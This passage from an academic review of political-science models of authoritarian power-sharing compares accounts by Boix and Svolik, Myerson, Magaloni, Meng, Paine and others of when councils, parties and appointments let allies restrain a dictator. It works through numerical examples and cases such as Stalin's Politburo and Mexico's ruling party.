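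The purges also suggest that a ruler can gain by destroying power that he cannot take over himself. McGovern argues that a purge may weaken a ruler, because he loses powerful supporters, and still improve his position relative to everyone else's. Suppose he controls 40 units of power and his allies control 60, of which one faction has 30. If he destroys that faction, his share rises from 40 per cent to 57 per cent, even if he takes over none of its power. If he also loses 5 of his own units in the purge, his share still rises to 54 per cent. The newcomers who replace the victims depend more on him, and the survivors have lost people they trusted, which makes a joint rebellion harder to organise. McGovern accepts that a purge increases the danger of a coup in the short term, but she expects a ruler who survives that danger to be safer afterward.

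Stalin was also an exception among Soviet leaders. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who classifies Soviet rule as a dictatorship only under Stalin and as an oligarchy the rest of the time. Stalin's successors lacked his independence from the party elite, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964. An established autocracy can therefore end with the ruler who built it, even if the regime survives.

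### When both sides can see the balance shifting

Rulers can also make themselves safer by adding allies. In Timoneda's (2020) model, a weak ruler expands his coalition, which reduces the relative power of any plotters, and then creates visible institutions to advertise his support. Both moves make a coup less likely to begin and less likely to succeed. Timoneda's example is Rafael Trujillo, who took power in the Dominican Republic in 1930 and ruled for about thirty years. In Svolik's model, a ruler becomes safer at his allies' expense, whereas Trujillo's new supporters gained a place in the regime. But Trujillo might later have used the safety they gave him to turn on them.

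Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, shows that a ruler's growing power can cause conflict even if he cannot hide it. In the model, a ruler decides how to divide a regular revenue with an opposition that may fight him for all of it. His power is his probability of winning that fight. The winner pays a one-time cost and keeps all the revenue from then on. The opposition gets fewer chances to fight as the ruler grows stronger. When it cannot fight, he can sometimes increase his power, up to a physical limit that depends on conditions such as military technology, geography and logistics. Both sides observe all of this as it happens.

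An opposition that expects the ruler to grow stronger has a reason to fight early. Suppose a fight costs the winner one year's revenue, and both sides value next year's revenue at 90 per cent of this year's. At even odds, fighting is worth 45 per cent of the total future revenue to the opposition. If the ruler's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, fighting is worth only 18 per cent. The opposition will be tempted to fight while the odds are even unless the ruler can convince it that he will stop gaining power.

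Some earlier models avoided this difficulty by letting a ruler choose his level of power once, at the start of his reign. Luo objects that this assumes the ruler has already committed himself not to take more later. In Luo's model, the ruler can take more whenever an opportunity arises. But when the physical limit on his power is neither very high nor very low, both sides can settle on a lower, "permissible" limit. The ruler increases his power up to that limit and then stops, because the opposition would fight him if he went further.

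This result supports Svolik's claim that rulers tend to accumulate power, but shows that this need not end in established autocracy. A ruler may grow stronger in his early years and then share power peacefully for the rest of his life. Tenure data alone would not distinguish him from a ruler who had escaped his allies' control, since both would stay in power for a long time.

The two sides can settle on such a limit only under certain conditions. If the physical limit is extremely high, the ruler cannot credibly promise restraint, presumably because he could become almost invincible. If it is extremely low, he again has no reason to hold back, probably because the opposition would not fight over so small an increase. Above that low range, giving the ruler more room to grow, or more frequent chances to do so, can make him easier to restrain, because the opposition has more to fear from a seizure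 and its threat to fight becomes more believable.

Even when an agreement is possible, the two sides may fail to reach it. If the ruler expects the opposition to fight, and the opposition expects him to take all the power he can, each has reason to act as the other fears. Luo uses this to interpret Meng and Paine's finding that regimes that began in rebellion are more likely to share power. People who have fought on the same side may be less suspicious of one another. This could also help explain why the rebel leaders in Sudduth and Bell are so secure, without assuming that those leaders have made their allies powerless.

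Communication helps the two sides overcome such suspicions, but Luo finds that it also makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint. One plausible reason is that both sides would rather negotiate than fight after the ruler seizes more power, and a ruler who expects this has less to fear from seizing it. A council where a ruler and his allies can talk might therefore prevent a needless coup but also weaken the threat that keeps him from taking their power.

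## Boix and Svolik on when councils, parties and legislatures hold

In Luo's model, talking makes it harder for a ruler to commit to restraint. Boix and Svolik see a benefit in regular meetings, where allies can check what the ruler tells them about the state's income. The benefit lasts only while the allies are strong enough to remove him.

### Bad years and broken promises

Suppose a ruler has promised the provincial bosses who support him a share of the state's oil income. One year he pays them nothing and says that the price of oil has collapsed and the treasury is empty. He may be telling the truth, but he would say the same if he had kept the money, and only he and his finance minister have seen the accounts.

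A ruler can cheat his allies by refusing to share the income or by understating it. The allies lose the same amount either way, and unless they can see the accounts, they can't tell either kind of cheating from a bad year.

When the ruler reports a bad year and doesn't pay his allies, they can only rebel or accept it. If they always accepted it, he would report a bad year every year. To keep him honest, they must threaten to rebel whenever they aren't paid, so they will sometimes rebel against a ruler who has done nothing wrong. This is why Boix and Svolik call rebellion a crude deterrent. The allies in Svolik's work face the same difficulty when they have to judge whether a transfer of officers is routine or a seizure of power.

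Institutions can reduce these mistakes. Boix and Svolik mention regular reviews of government revenue and spending, and councils that the ruler must consult on major policies. Allies who have seen the accounts can accept a bad year without suspecting fraud. The rules also help because all the allies can see when a ruler cancels the review or withholds the figures, and they can treat that as they would a refusal to pay.

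Boix and Svolik's allies all know that they haven't been paid, but they need to find out why. At Myerson's court, by contrast, a captain always knows whether the ruler has cheated him, and only the other captains have to find out.

In a 2009 draft of their paper, Boix and Svolik argue that an institution must make a ruler's promises believable before it can win over opponents, because a new recruit has the same reason to doubt those promises as an old supporter. They are replying to other scholars, who think that autocrats create legislatures to win over their opponents.

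### The odds of a successful rebellion

In the model, the ruler himself controls a share *L* of the country's power, for instance through a personal guard. A coalition needs a share *K* to take office. If *L* is less than *K*, the ruler must recruit allies who together hold the remaining *K* − *L*. There are many allies, and no single one is strong enough to threaten him.

Each year is good with probability *g*. In a good year, the regime has benefits worth 1 to distribute, and the ruler has promised his allies a share *b* of them. In a bad year, there is nothing to distribute. If the allies receive nothing, each considers deserting to a challenger. A deserter gains *C* if the rebellion succeeds and suffers a punishment *F* if it fails. An ally who stays loyal gets nothing that year.

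As in the game with two allies, there could be one equilibrium in which everyone rebels and another in which nobody does. Boix and Svolik avoid this by using a *global game*, a type of model in which each player has slightly different private information. In their model, each ally has a slightly inaccurate impression of the regime's strength and doesn't know the others' impressions.

An ally who thinks the regime is about to collapse will rebel whatever the others do. A slightly less pessimistic ally knows that some colleagues probably hold the bleaker view and will rebel, so he joins them. This persuades allies who are a little less pessimistic still. The same reasoning works in the other direction, starting with allies who think the regime is invulnerable and so stay loyal. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off. Allies rebel if they believe the regime is weaker than the cut-off,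 and otherwise stay loyal.

An ally exactly at the cut-off thinks every proportion of the others joining him, from none to all, is equally likely. Suppose he gains 1 if the rebellion succeeds and loses 0.5 if it fails. He is then willing to rebel if the chance of success is at least one in three. The chance is exactly one in three if the rebellion needs two-thirds of the allies to succeed.

This makes it possible to calculate the ruler's danger. If he controls 0.4 of all power and needs 0.7 to rule, his allies hold 0.3. If two-thirds of them desert, he keeps 0.5. How much power he needs to survive the rebellion depends on the strength of the regime at the time. If every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely, he will fall half the time. In general, the probability that a rebellion succeeds after he has broken his promise is

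*q* = 1 − (*LC* + *KF*)/(*C* + *F*)

A ruler who controls more power is harder to overthrow. Punishing failed rebels severely also makes him safer, but it makes his promises harder to believe. If the punishment in this example rose from 0.5 to 2, the chance of a successful rebellion would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. A challenger who can offer the allies more makes the ruler less safe but his promises easier to believe, because the ruler knows that his allies could back the challenger instead.

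In Boix and Svolik's 2009 draft, the allies are uncertain about the challenger's offer instead of the regime's strength. They show that paying an ally one unit more deters him from rebelling exactly as much as adding one unit to the punishment for a failed rebellion. A ruler can therefore replace rewards with repression if repression is cheaper.

### When the ruler keeps his word

A ruler who pays his allies in a good year keeps 1 − *b* and stays in office. If he keeps everything, he has 1, but only if he survives the rebellion. Let *d* be his patience, meaning what a benefit next year is worth to him as a fraction of the same benefit today, and let *V* be the value of still being in office at the start of next year. He will keep his promise if

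1 − *b* + *dV* ≥ (1 − *q*)(1 + *dV*)

Institutions affect this choice by changing *V*. Without them, an honest ruler faces a rebellion in every bad year, so he loses office with probability *q*(1 − *g*) each year. Institutions let his allies see that the year was bad, so he is safe as long as he keeps his word. This makes office worth more to him, and he has more to lose by cheating.

Solving for *d* gives the least patience that a ruler needs if his allies are to believe him. Without institutions it is

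*d* ≥ (*b* − *q*) / [(1 − *q*)(*b* − *q*(1 − *g*))]

and with institutions it is

*d* ≥ (*b* − *q*) / [*b* − *q* + *qg*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose a coalition needs 70 per cent of all power to rule, the ruler has promised his allies 80 per cent of the benefits, and four years in five are good. A rebel again gains 1 from success and loses 0.5 from failure. The ruler values next year's benefits at 85 per cent of this year's, so his allies can trust him if the required patience is at most 0.85.

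| Ruler's own share of power (*L*) | Chance that a rebellion succeeds (*q*) | Patience needed without institutions | Patience needed with institutions | Result if the ruler's patience is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.51 | 0.47 | He keeps his word either way |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.79 | He keeps his word only with institutions |
| 0.6 | 37% | 0.94 | 0.88 | He cheats either way |
| 0.7 | – | – | – | He governs without allies |

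The ruler with 0.4 is only just untrustworthy without institutions. Remaining in office is worth 0.68 to him, so he values keeping his promise at 0.78 and breaking it at 0.79. Institutions raise the value of remaining in office to 1.07, even though his allies are no better armed than before. Keeping his promise is then worth 1.11 and breaking it 0.95.

The weakest ruler in the table also has reason to want a council, even though his allies would believe him without one. If he always kept his word but could not prove it, he would have a 14 per cent chance of losing office each year and about a 22 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A council would remove this danger, so Boix and Svolik expect rulers with institutions to stay in office longer, and they test this with data on tenure.

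Gehlbach and colleagues ask whether institutions in dictatorships have any power of their own or only reflect the underlying distribution of power. In this example, the answer depends on the ruler's strength. If he controls between about 39 and 52 per cent of all power, he keeps his word only if there is a council. A weaker ruler would keep it without one, and a stronger ruler would break it even with one.

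Institutions also matter more in an unstable economy. If only three years in five were good, the ruler with 0.4 would need a patience of 1 to be trusted without institutions, so he could not be trusted if he discounted the future at all. With institutions he would need 0.83. If 19 years in 20 were good, he would need 0.77 without institutions and 0.76 with them. A council would hardly matter then, because the allies would seldom have reason to check.

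These calculations assume that an institution reveals the state's income completely. Boix and Svolik say the argument would be similar if the allies' information were imperfect, provided they all received much the same information. But a legislature that sees only the budget the ruler chooses to publish may reveal little. Even good information would not be enough by Meng's test of access to the state.

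### Too strong to be trusted, too weak to rule alone

The ruler with 0.6 would be less safe than either a weaker ruler with a council or a stronger one who needed no allies. He is strong enough to gain from cheating, so his allies don't believe him, but he still needs them. He cheats whenever there is something to share, and they consider backing every challenger who appears. With a 37 per cent chance of falling each year, he would last less than three years on average.

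In the example, this unstable zone runs from about 0.52 to 0.7 if the ruler has institutions, and from about 0.39 to 0.7 if he has none. The danger hardly declines towards the upper end. At 0.69 he would still face a 31 per cent risk each year. That risk would vanish once he reached 0.7 and could dismiss his last allies. Real rulers would struggle to judge when they had reached this point, since nobody can measure power so exactly.

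A ruler who recruits more allies than he needs becomes harder to trust, because each additional ally strengthens him against a rebellion by the others. If he enlarged his coalition from 0.7 to 0.8 of all power, a rebellion's chance of success would fall from 37 to 33 per cent, and the patience he needed when institutions were in place would rise from 0.88 to 0.90. Timoneda's weak ruler expands his coalition to get this protection against rebellion.

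He could do better by giving up some of his power. If he transferred a tenth of the country's power to his allies, perhaps by letting them command part of his guard, he would have 0.5 left. With a council, he would then need a patience of 0.84, and his allies could believe him. This helps only if he can't easily take the troops back.

The ruler could also promise less. If he owed his allies 76 per cent of the benefits instead of 80, he would be trustworthy with a council even at 0.6. The unstable zone therefore depends on the allies insisting on a share that suited an earlier balance of power. Boix and Svolik write in the draft that power-sharing may break down after a shift in power unless the two sides renegotiate the allies' share. An agreement may be hard to reach, because the allies may not know how much stronger the ruler has become, and a ruler who has reduced their share once may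 well ask to reduce it again.

The formulas take the ruler's share of power as fixed. If he can increase it, he may be willing to cross the unstable zone. In the example, ruling without allies would be worth 5.3 to him, about five times as much as sharing power under a council. Suppose he has 0.6 of the power and would need two more years to reach 0.7, with a 37 per cent risk of being overthrown each year. He would have only a 40 per cent chance of getting there, but trying would be worth about 2.3 to him, more than twice as much as keeping his word. A council that prevents cheating over money may therefore fail to prevent the gradual seizures of power that Svolik describes, unless it also lets the allies see and stop them.

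Boix and Svolik use Mexico's early history as an example of the unstable zone. According to their draft, the country had more than 50 presidents in the four decades after independence in 1821, or about one every nine months. Strongmen and military commanders repeatedly seized power by force, and no working institutions restrained them. In 1929 the country's political leaders founded the National Revolutionary Party, later renamed the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which brought peaceful successions every six years.

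The early presidents may have fallen so quickly because they were weak and had many rivals of similar strength, so the contrast doesn't show that they were too strong for their allies to trust. Porfirio Díaz, who dominated Mexico from 1876 to 1911 by force and fraudulent elections, fits the model better as a ruler who had passed through the unstable zone. Testing the explanation properly would require knowing how much power each president controlled apart from his allies.

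The boundaries of the zone also depend on how one models a rebellion. In the 2009 draft, the rebels must be strong enough to form a government. If governing takes 70 per cent of all power, no coalition could replace a ruler who controlled more than 30 per cent. Under the later formula, a ruler with 60 per cent can still fall. Both versions support the argument that allies lose the ability to restrain a ruler as he grows stronger, but the percentages are not estimates for any actual regime.

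### What happened to Stalin's Politburo

The Soviet Politburo is a useful case because it kept the same formal rules while the balance of power around it changed. Boix and Svolik describe it as a collective leadership from 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, and again after Stalin's death in 1953. In those periods its members discussed and decided the main questions together and generally followed the rules on membership, agenda and voting.

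Between the purges and his death, Stalin made the important decisions with a smaller group of four to eight men. He chose who belonged to it, what it discussed, and when and where it met. The group often met late at night, and nobody kept a record. The Politburo had hardly changed on paper, so a researcher who only counted institutions would have missed the difference.

Boix and Svolik argue that the Politburo stopped working because Stalin had become too powerful. They support this with two periods in which the balance of power between him and his associates shifted for other reasons. The demands of the Second World War gave his associates more independence in running their parts of the government. As soon as the war ended, he attacked them one after another to restore his control.

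Between 1950 and 1952, Stalin's health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The rest of the group kept meeting without him as the Bureau of the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government's executive body. It held 39 formal meetings in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. The members set up committees and agreed on rules for membership and agendas, which later became the basis of the revived collective leadership.

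These meetings show that men of roughly equal power could quickly create working institutions once the dominant figure was absent. Because he was absent, they don't show that those institutions could have restrained him. The wartime evidence is weaker still, because his associates gained some independence but did not use it to establish rules that protected them when he turned on them.

The years before the purges also fit the argument poorly. Boix and Svolik write that collective leadership was open enough to alert members if their leader tried to evade the rules and concentrate power. Yet Stalin defeated his rivals in the 1920s while the Politburo still worked this way, in full view of its members. So information helped them only if they were also willing to act together against him.

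They came closer to doing so under Khrushchev. In 1957 several senior leaders suspected that his campaign against Stalin's legacy and his growing habit of acting alone were preparation for removing them. They tried to depose him and failed. Boix and Svolik note that the members on each side considered which camp was stronger, how they would fare under another leader, and how to end up on the winning side. Allies in the model make the same calculations. But the attempt shows that meeting regularly with a ruler does not settle every doubt about his intentions.

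### The dispute with Myerson

Boix and Svolik object that Myerson's account of why captains desert together puts too much weight on shared norms and too little on the balance of power. In the 2009 draft they accept that shared beliefs could coordinate a rebellion, but they doubt that such beliefs determine whether allies rebel when the stakes are so high. They expect allies to consider how power is distributed and what they gain by supporting the ruler.

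Boix and Svolik also have a technical reason for this view. As long as all the allies rebelling and none rebelling are both equilibria, changing the allies' pay, the punishment for failure or the number of rebels needed does not affect which one occurs. Their model gives one prediction for each set of conditions, and the odds of a rebellion change with each condition.

Myerson's text contains a partial answer. His captains can't make a promise believable just by agreeing to believe it. In his numerical example, no shared belief would persuade six captains to fight 30. The cost of battle, the frequency of challenges and the available revenue determine which arrangements are possible, and which of these arises depends on expectations. Myerson says his definite predictions concern only the size of the leaders' forces. Who becomes a leader depends on social expectations that the model does not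 determine.

Myerson's argument is more open to criticism on the strength of the court. He assumes that a ruler who loses the trust of a strong court falls at once, which in Boix and Svolik's terms means that a rebellion always succeeds (*q* = 1). Any ruler would then keep his word, however impatient he was. Under this assumption, Myerson can explain why a leader wants a strong court but not how it becomes weak. In Boix and Svolik's model, the court weakens as the ruler's share of power grows.

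The two accounts also differ on why Stalin's colleagues could not credibly threaten to remove him. Boix and Svolik argue that he controlled too much power. In Myerson's account, the colleagues were too suspicious of one another to act together, even if they would have been strong enough to remove him. The meetings of 1950 to 1952 are consistent with both accounts, since Stalin's absence gave his colleagues more power and let them talk more freely.

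Boix and Svolik get a single prediction only if each ally is unsure what the others know about the regime's strength. A council may reduce this uncertainty. If its members look at the accounts together and see that the treasury is empty and the army unpaid, each knows that the regime is weak and that the others know it too. Then it may again be possible either that all of them rebel or that none do, depending on what they expect of one another, as Myerson argues. Boix and Svolik could reply that allies may discuss revenue openly but must still plot in secret, as their draft assumes. This assumption is plausible for a politburo whose members fear informers, but less so for a council of nobles who bring their own troops to the capital.

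The theories differ most clearly when a ruler gains power but his allies still trust one another. Myerson would expect the court to hold as long as its members still believed they would all desert a ruler who cheated one of them. Boix and Svolik would expect it to fail once the ruler was strong enough to survive their desertion. They look for evidence in events that changed how much rulers depended on their allies, such as shifts in exports and the loss of foreign support after the Cold War.

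## The view that institutions bind only when they hand over real power

Boix and Svolik's council helps allies catch a ruler who cheats, but the ruler can often fill it with his own men or shut it down. Some sceptics therefore argue that an institution restrains him only if it transfers power that he can't easily take back, while others doubt that institutions restrain him at all.

### Control over appointments

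In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) describes a rival who must decide whether to stay loyal to a dictator or conspire against him. If the rival stays loyal, he has no means to rebel, so the dictator has no reason to reward him. If he conspires, he gains some power of his own and a chance to seize the rest. Magaloni argues that the dictator cannot buy off a strong conspirator, because the conspirator can take the money and rebel anyway.

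Suppose the dictator's office is worth 100. Conspiring costs the rival 10 and brings him a fifth of that value, perhaps because he can now tax one region himself. Rebelling costs another 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of success. Loyalty is worth nothing to him, conspiring without rebelling is worth 10, and rebelling is worth 20. A bribe of 15 raises the value of conspiring without rebelling to 25 and of rebelling to 35, so he still rebels.

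In Magaloni's solution, the dictator lets a ruling party decide who gets government posts, so that loyal members can expect to rise. Suppose that from next year the rival has an even chance each year of holding a post worth 3, and that the value of these posts grows by 5 per cent a year. If he values income next year at 90 per cent of the same income this year, loyalty is worth about 25 to him, more than rebellion. Without the growth, loyalty would be worth only 13.5. With the growth but a 10 per cent chance each year that the party collapses, it would be worth about 8. The party must therefore control promotion, and its members must expect it to last.

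Magaloni's main example is Mexico. Plutarco Elías Calles, the ruling party's founder, persuaded the other revolutionary warlords to join by ruling out his own re-election, and the change of president every six years gave ambitious men hope of a turn in office. But Calles went on controlling his successors, and the ban on re-election did not restrain him until one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, used the presidency to build up his own power and sent Calles into exile in 1936.

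Magaloni also argues that multiparty elections strengthen a ruling party against its leader, even if the opposition has no hope of winning. An unhappy faction can leave and run against him, which is less dangerous for its members than attempting a coup, so he must offer factions more to keep them in the party. She thinks seats in a legislature do much less, because a dictator can usually ignore the people who hold them.

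This account depends on who controls the party. Stalin also let a party fill the important posts, but he largely controlled its choices, so he gave up little. Magaloni does not try to explain how a party becomes independent enough to be credible. She accepts that the dictator can still purge its members, but argues that he will limit the purges because too many would drive the remaining members to conspire. Boix and Svolik could reply that this is their own argument, since the threat of rebellion restrains the ruler and the party's rules help members recognise an abuse. Myerson could add that a promised promotion is a debt like the one the ruler in his model owes to governors, and that the ruler will honour it only if other officials are watching.

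### Ministers who could become rivals

Meng would count a party as a constraint only if it gave other people a base from which to challenge the leader. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mobutu Sese Seko made his party the only legal one, but the party was subservient to him and he regularly purged the elite. Between 1946 and 2008, almost half of the ruling parties in regimes that scholars class as dominant-party did not outlive their founding leader's death or departure.

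Appointments to powerful posts are different, Meng argues, because they shift power away from a leader even if he chooses the appointees himself. A defence minister, as Meng and colleagues explain, manages military appointments and deals directly with the most senior officers, so he may be able to stage a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. A vice president whom the constitution names as successor gives the rest of the elite someone to rally around.

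Her model has two periods, each with an income of 1 to divide. The leader makes an offer, and the elite either accepts it or fights. The elite's chance of winning changes from one period to the next, and both sides always know what it is. Fighting destroys part of the income, and the winner keeps the rest from then on.

Suppose fighting destroys 10 per cent of the income, and the elite's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. If that chance is 85 per cent today, fighting is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.53 to the elite. The leader can offer at most 1 today, and tomorrow he will pay only what the elite could gain by fighting then, which is 0.405 on average. The total is 1.405, which is less than 1.53, so the elite will fight.

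The leader can prevent this by giving the elite offices that will make it stronger later. If the offices guarantee the elite a chance of at least 28 per cent, its average chance rises from 45 to 59 per cent and its expected payment rises to 0.53. The elite then accepts, and the leader can expect 0.47 over the two periods, compared with 0.27 if he had refused and fought.

In general, the leader can manage without institutions as long as the elite's current chance of winning is no higher than

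1/(2σ) + *p̄*/4

where σ is the fraction of income that survives a fight and *p̄* is the highest chance the elite can ever have. In the example this threshold is 78 per cent. It is so high partly because the model has only two periods. With a longer future, one year's income would cover less of what the elite could win by fighting, so the leader would need institutions sooner.

A leader who is weak today but likely to grow stronger most needs to hand over offices, because the elite cannot count on keeping its present strength. If his weakness is likely to last, the elite can expect to be able to threaten him later. For instance, if the elite's current chance of removing him is 77 per cent, he must hand over offices when the highest possible chance is 80 per cent, but not when it is 90.

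Meng illustrates this with two founding presidents who took office in 1960. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon was unpopular, and many people saw him as a collaborator with the French colonial authorities. He gave cabinet posts to other powerful politicians, including the leader of a regional party, and his own ethnic and regional allies often held less than their share. In 1975 he appointed Paul Biya prime minister and constitutional successor, and Biya took over when Ahidjo retired in 1982. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a hero of the independence movement with few serious rivals. He often left the vice presidency and the defence ministry vacant, and relied on French officials to run the state. He died in office in 1993, and a coup removed his successor six years later.

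The cases fit Meng's claim about which leaders share power, but two countries can't show how common the pattern is. It is less clear whether the appointments restrained anyone. Biya's post gave him real power. He and Ahidjo soon fell out, and in 1984 a Cameroonian court sentenced Ahidjo in his absence to death for plotting against the government. But Biya then ruled for decades, and in 2008 parliament abolished the presidential term limits that Meng lists among the country's constraints.

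Meng's model also leaves out the problems that Myerson, and Boix and Svolik, think a council solves. She treats the elite as a single player who knows everything the leader knows, so its members don't need to coordinate or check the accounts. The model can therefore show that transferring power works, but not that it is the only thing that works. Myerson could also point out that a designated successor is useful partly because he helps the elite act together, as a court does. Boix and Svolik can accept her main point, because in their model a ruler becomes easier to trust when he gives some of his power to his allies.

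### Why a ruler may refuse to share power

A minister with enough power to defend himself can also use it to attack the ruler. In 1979 a peace agreement in Chad divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister used his troops against the government and had won by 1982. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, uses this case to illustrate why a ruler may refuse to share power even when refusal means war.

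In Paine's model, a ruler and an opposition divide an income of 1 every year. In dangerous years the opposition can revolt, and the ruler can offer it money for that year. In quiet years it gets only the share he has permanently given up. If dangerous years are rare, temporary payments aren't enough, and he can prevent a revolt only by sharing power. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a yearly income but also raises its chance of winning a revolt.

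The guaranteed income costs the ruler nothing overall, because the opposition demands less on top of it in dangerous years. He loses only because the opposition is now stronger, and he must pay it as much as it could expect to gain by fighting. Suppose its chance of winning is 60 per cent before he shares power:

| Share of income that war destroys | Opposition's chance of winning after he shares power | Ruler's average income if he shares power | Ruler's average income if he lets the opposition revolt | His choice |
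|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.30 | Shares power |
| 25% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.30 | Accepts war |
| 10% | 70% | 0.37 | 0.36 | Shares power |
| 10% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.36 | Accepts war |

Paine's ruler shares power only if the resulting increase in the opposition's chance of winning a war, multiplied by the share of income that would survive the war, is no larger than the share the war would destroy. This ruler wants income and will risk his office to keep more of it, whereas Magaloni assumes that dictators want above all to stay in office.

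In the second row, war leaves the ruler with 0.30 and the opposition with 0.45. Both would be better off if he kept 0.40 and gave the opposition 0.60. But once he had shared power, the opposition could expect 0.71 from a revolt and would demand that much. Here the opposition cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

Even a ruler who is willing to share power may delay. An opposition that expects a deal soon has a reason to take money now and wait, so the ruler may gamble that it will. The outcome depends on how often dangerous years occur. In an example where war destroys 25 per cent of the income, a deal raises the opposition's chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent, and both sides value next year at 85 per cent of this year, the ruler shares power in the first dangerous year if fewer than about 18 per cent of years are dangerous. If more than about 35 per cent are, he can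 manage with money alone. In between, he sometimes offers only money and the opposition sometimes revolts.

Paine also considers a ruler who gets chances to cancel the deal in quiet years. Suppose one year in ten is dangerous. Even if the ruler offered all the income, the opposition would accept only if it could block at least 80 per cent of his attempts to cancel. If sharing power did not strengthen the opposition, 62 per cent would be enough, because revolt would be less attractive. Arming the opposition therefore helps to keep the peace only if the arms improve its defence enough to offset the greater temptation to attack.

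Meng and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about postcolonial Africa. Philip Roessler and Meng both think a share in government makes it easier for rivals to stage a coup. Roessler expects rivals to attempt one because they doubt the ruler will let them keep their gains, while Meng expects them to stay loyal because their posts stop him from taking those gains away. Paine has suggested that the answer varies by country, and that promises were harder to believe where large precolonial states had left a history of war and slave raiding.

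The same objection applies to Myerson's court. Meng and colleagues argue that if captains can meet and agree to remove a ruler who cheats, they may also be able to remove one who has cheated nobody. Myerson can answer that his captains would lose their future pay if the ruler fell, so they have no reason to desert an honest one. That answer works for captains who want only their pay, but his model doesn't include captains who want to rule.

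Boix and Svolik's better reply is that if allies sometimes rebel because they mistake a bad year for fraud, a council that shows them the accounts can make the ruler safer without arming anyone. Paine's model rules out such mistakes because both sides always know how dangerous the year is and what the ruler is doing. Paine accepts that some institutions don't change the balance of power. He notes that European kings often required nobles to attend court to watch them and prevent regional rebellions. Myerson stresses that the same gatherings let vassals watch the king.

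### Legislatures for outsiders

An institution might also have little to do with the ruler's promises to his allies. In *Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion under Dictatorships*, Gandhi and Przeworski (2006) consider a dictator who may need other people's cooperation to generate income and may face a rebellion. He can offer policy concessions or a share of the money. They conclude that he offers more policy concessions and less money when he needs more cooperation, and more of both when the threat of rebellion is greater. They assume that policy concessions require legislatures and parties, and they test their predictions on all dictatorships between 1946 and 1996.

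A legislature suits this kind of bargaining because the dictator controls who enters. As Magaloni recounts their argument, groups can state their demands there without appearing to resist him, and both sides can compromise away from the public. In Jordan, for example, King Hussein offered the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over education and religious policy, and the Brotherhood moved its demands from the streets to the legislature. Buckles also finds in *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control* that opposition parties mobilise less against a government that gives them political appointments.

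Gandhi and Przeworski regard juntas, politburos and consultative councils as a dictator's first line of defence, against threats from within the elite, and legislatures and parties as his second, against threats from society. If they are right, we can infer little from the existence of a legislature about whether his generals can trust him.

Like Boix and Svolik, Magaloni objects that outsiders face the same problem as insiders. Once a group has given up its plans to rebel and taken its seats, the dictator can ignore its demands or expel it. This objection is strongest when the dictator only needs the threat of rebellion to end. If he needs continuing cooperation, the group can punish him by withdrawing it. Meng and colleagues give the example of medieval merchants, whose wealth was easy to hide from a king. Many kings granted towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on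 trade. The merchants could enforce this bargain without an army or a plan to overthrow the king.

Both accounts can be true of the same legislature, since the ruler's party and its opponents may sit in it together. This makes legislatures a poor test of Boix and Svolik's theory, because a researcher who knows only that a ruler allows one can't tell whether he is reassuring his allies or buying off his enemies.

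### Whether institutions have any effect of their own

Pepinsky (2014) goes furthest in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*. He reviews three prominent books on ruling parties and sets out two criticisms, one based on theories of how rational actors design institutions and the other on theories of social conflict. Both suggest that authoritarian institutions are *epiphenomenal*, meaning by-products of deeper political, social or economic relations with no effect of their own.

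If people choose institutions because they foresee the results, the institutions will reflect what those people already wanted and had the power to get. If the balance of power shifts, those who gain power will rewrite the rules. The same preferences and balance of power could then explain both why a regime has a strong party and why it is stable.

Suppose half of all rulers have strong allies and half have weak ones. Strong allies obtain a council 80 per cent of the time, and weak allies 20 per cent. Rulers with strong allies keep their promises 90 per cent of the time, and the others 30 per cent, whether or not they have a council. Then 78 per cent of rulers with councils would keep their promises, against 42 per cent of those without, even though the councils had no effect. The institutions approach, as Pepinsky (2014) describes it in *Authoritarianism*, focuses on observable institutional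 structures, so researchers who use it can easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the councils.

Boix and Svolik attribute the decline of Stalin's Politburo to a shift in the balance of power, which supports Pepinsky's view. But in their model, a council can change how a moderately strong ruler behaves, even if the balance of power explains why he created it.

That effect would be hard to detect. If every ruler who could benefit from a council created one, there would be no similar rulers without councils to compare them with. Pepinsky's criticism is therefore stronger against the evidence for institutions than against the theory. A rational ruler would also have little reason to accept a council that did nothing for him, unless he wanted it for show or to please foreign donors.

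Myerson can answer that underlying conditions don't fully explain why one ruler keeps his promises and another breaks them. The captains' expectations also matter, and a court helps them settle on the same ones. Pepinsky could still ask why only some captains have such a court. Myerson's reply is that leaders need one to compete with rivals who have one, but this again explains the court by the conditions leaders face.

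### Where the accounts differ

Except for Gandhi and Przeworski, who are mainly concerned with outsiders, these writers are trying to explain what a council, party or ministry adds to the allies' power over the ruler. Myerson, like Boix and Svolik, thinks it can add information and coordination while the balance of power stays the same. Magaloni and Meng think it must change that balance by shifting control over careers or the means to fight away from the ruler. Paine agrees that sharing power usually changes the balance, and treats this as a reason for rulers to refuse to share it. In the view Pepinsky sets out, the institution only reflects a balance that already exists.

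These views lead to different predictions. Suppose a ruler closes his council but leaves his allies their troops and offices. Boix and Svolik would expect more mistaken rebellions, and would expect some rulers who had kept their word to begin cheating. If the council only displayed the allies' strength, little should change. Meng's model also predicts little change, as long as the allies keep their offices.

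Suppose the ruler appoints a man with no following as defence minister. Meng would expect the minister to build support and become harder to cheat. If offices only reflect existing power, the ruler should be able to dismiss him as easily as before. An information-sharing council would not protect him either, unless other allies were willing to fight for him.

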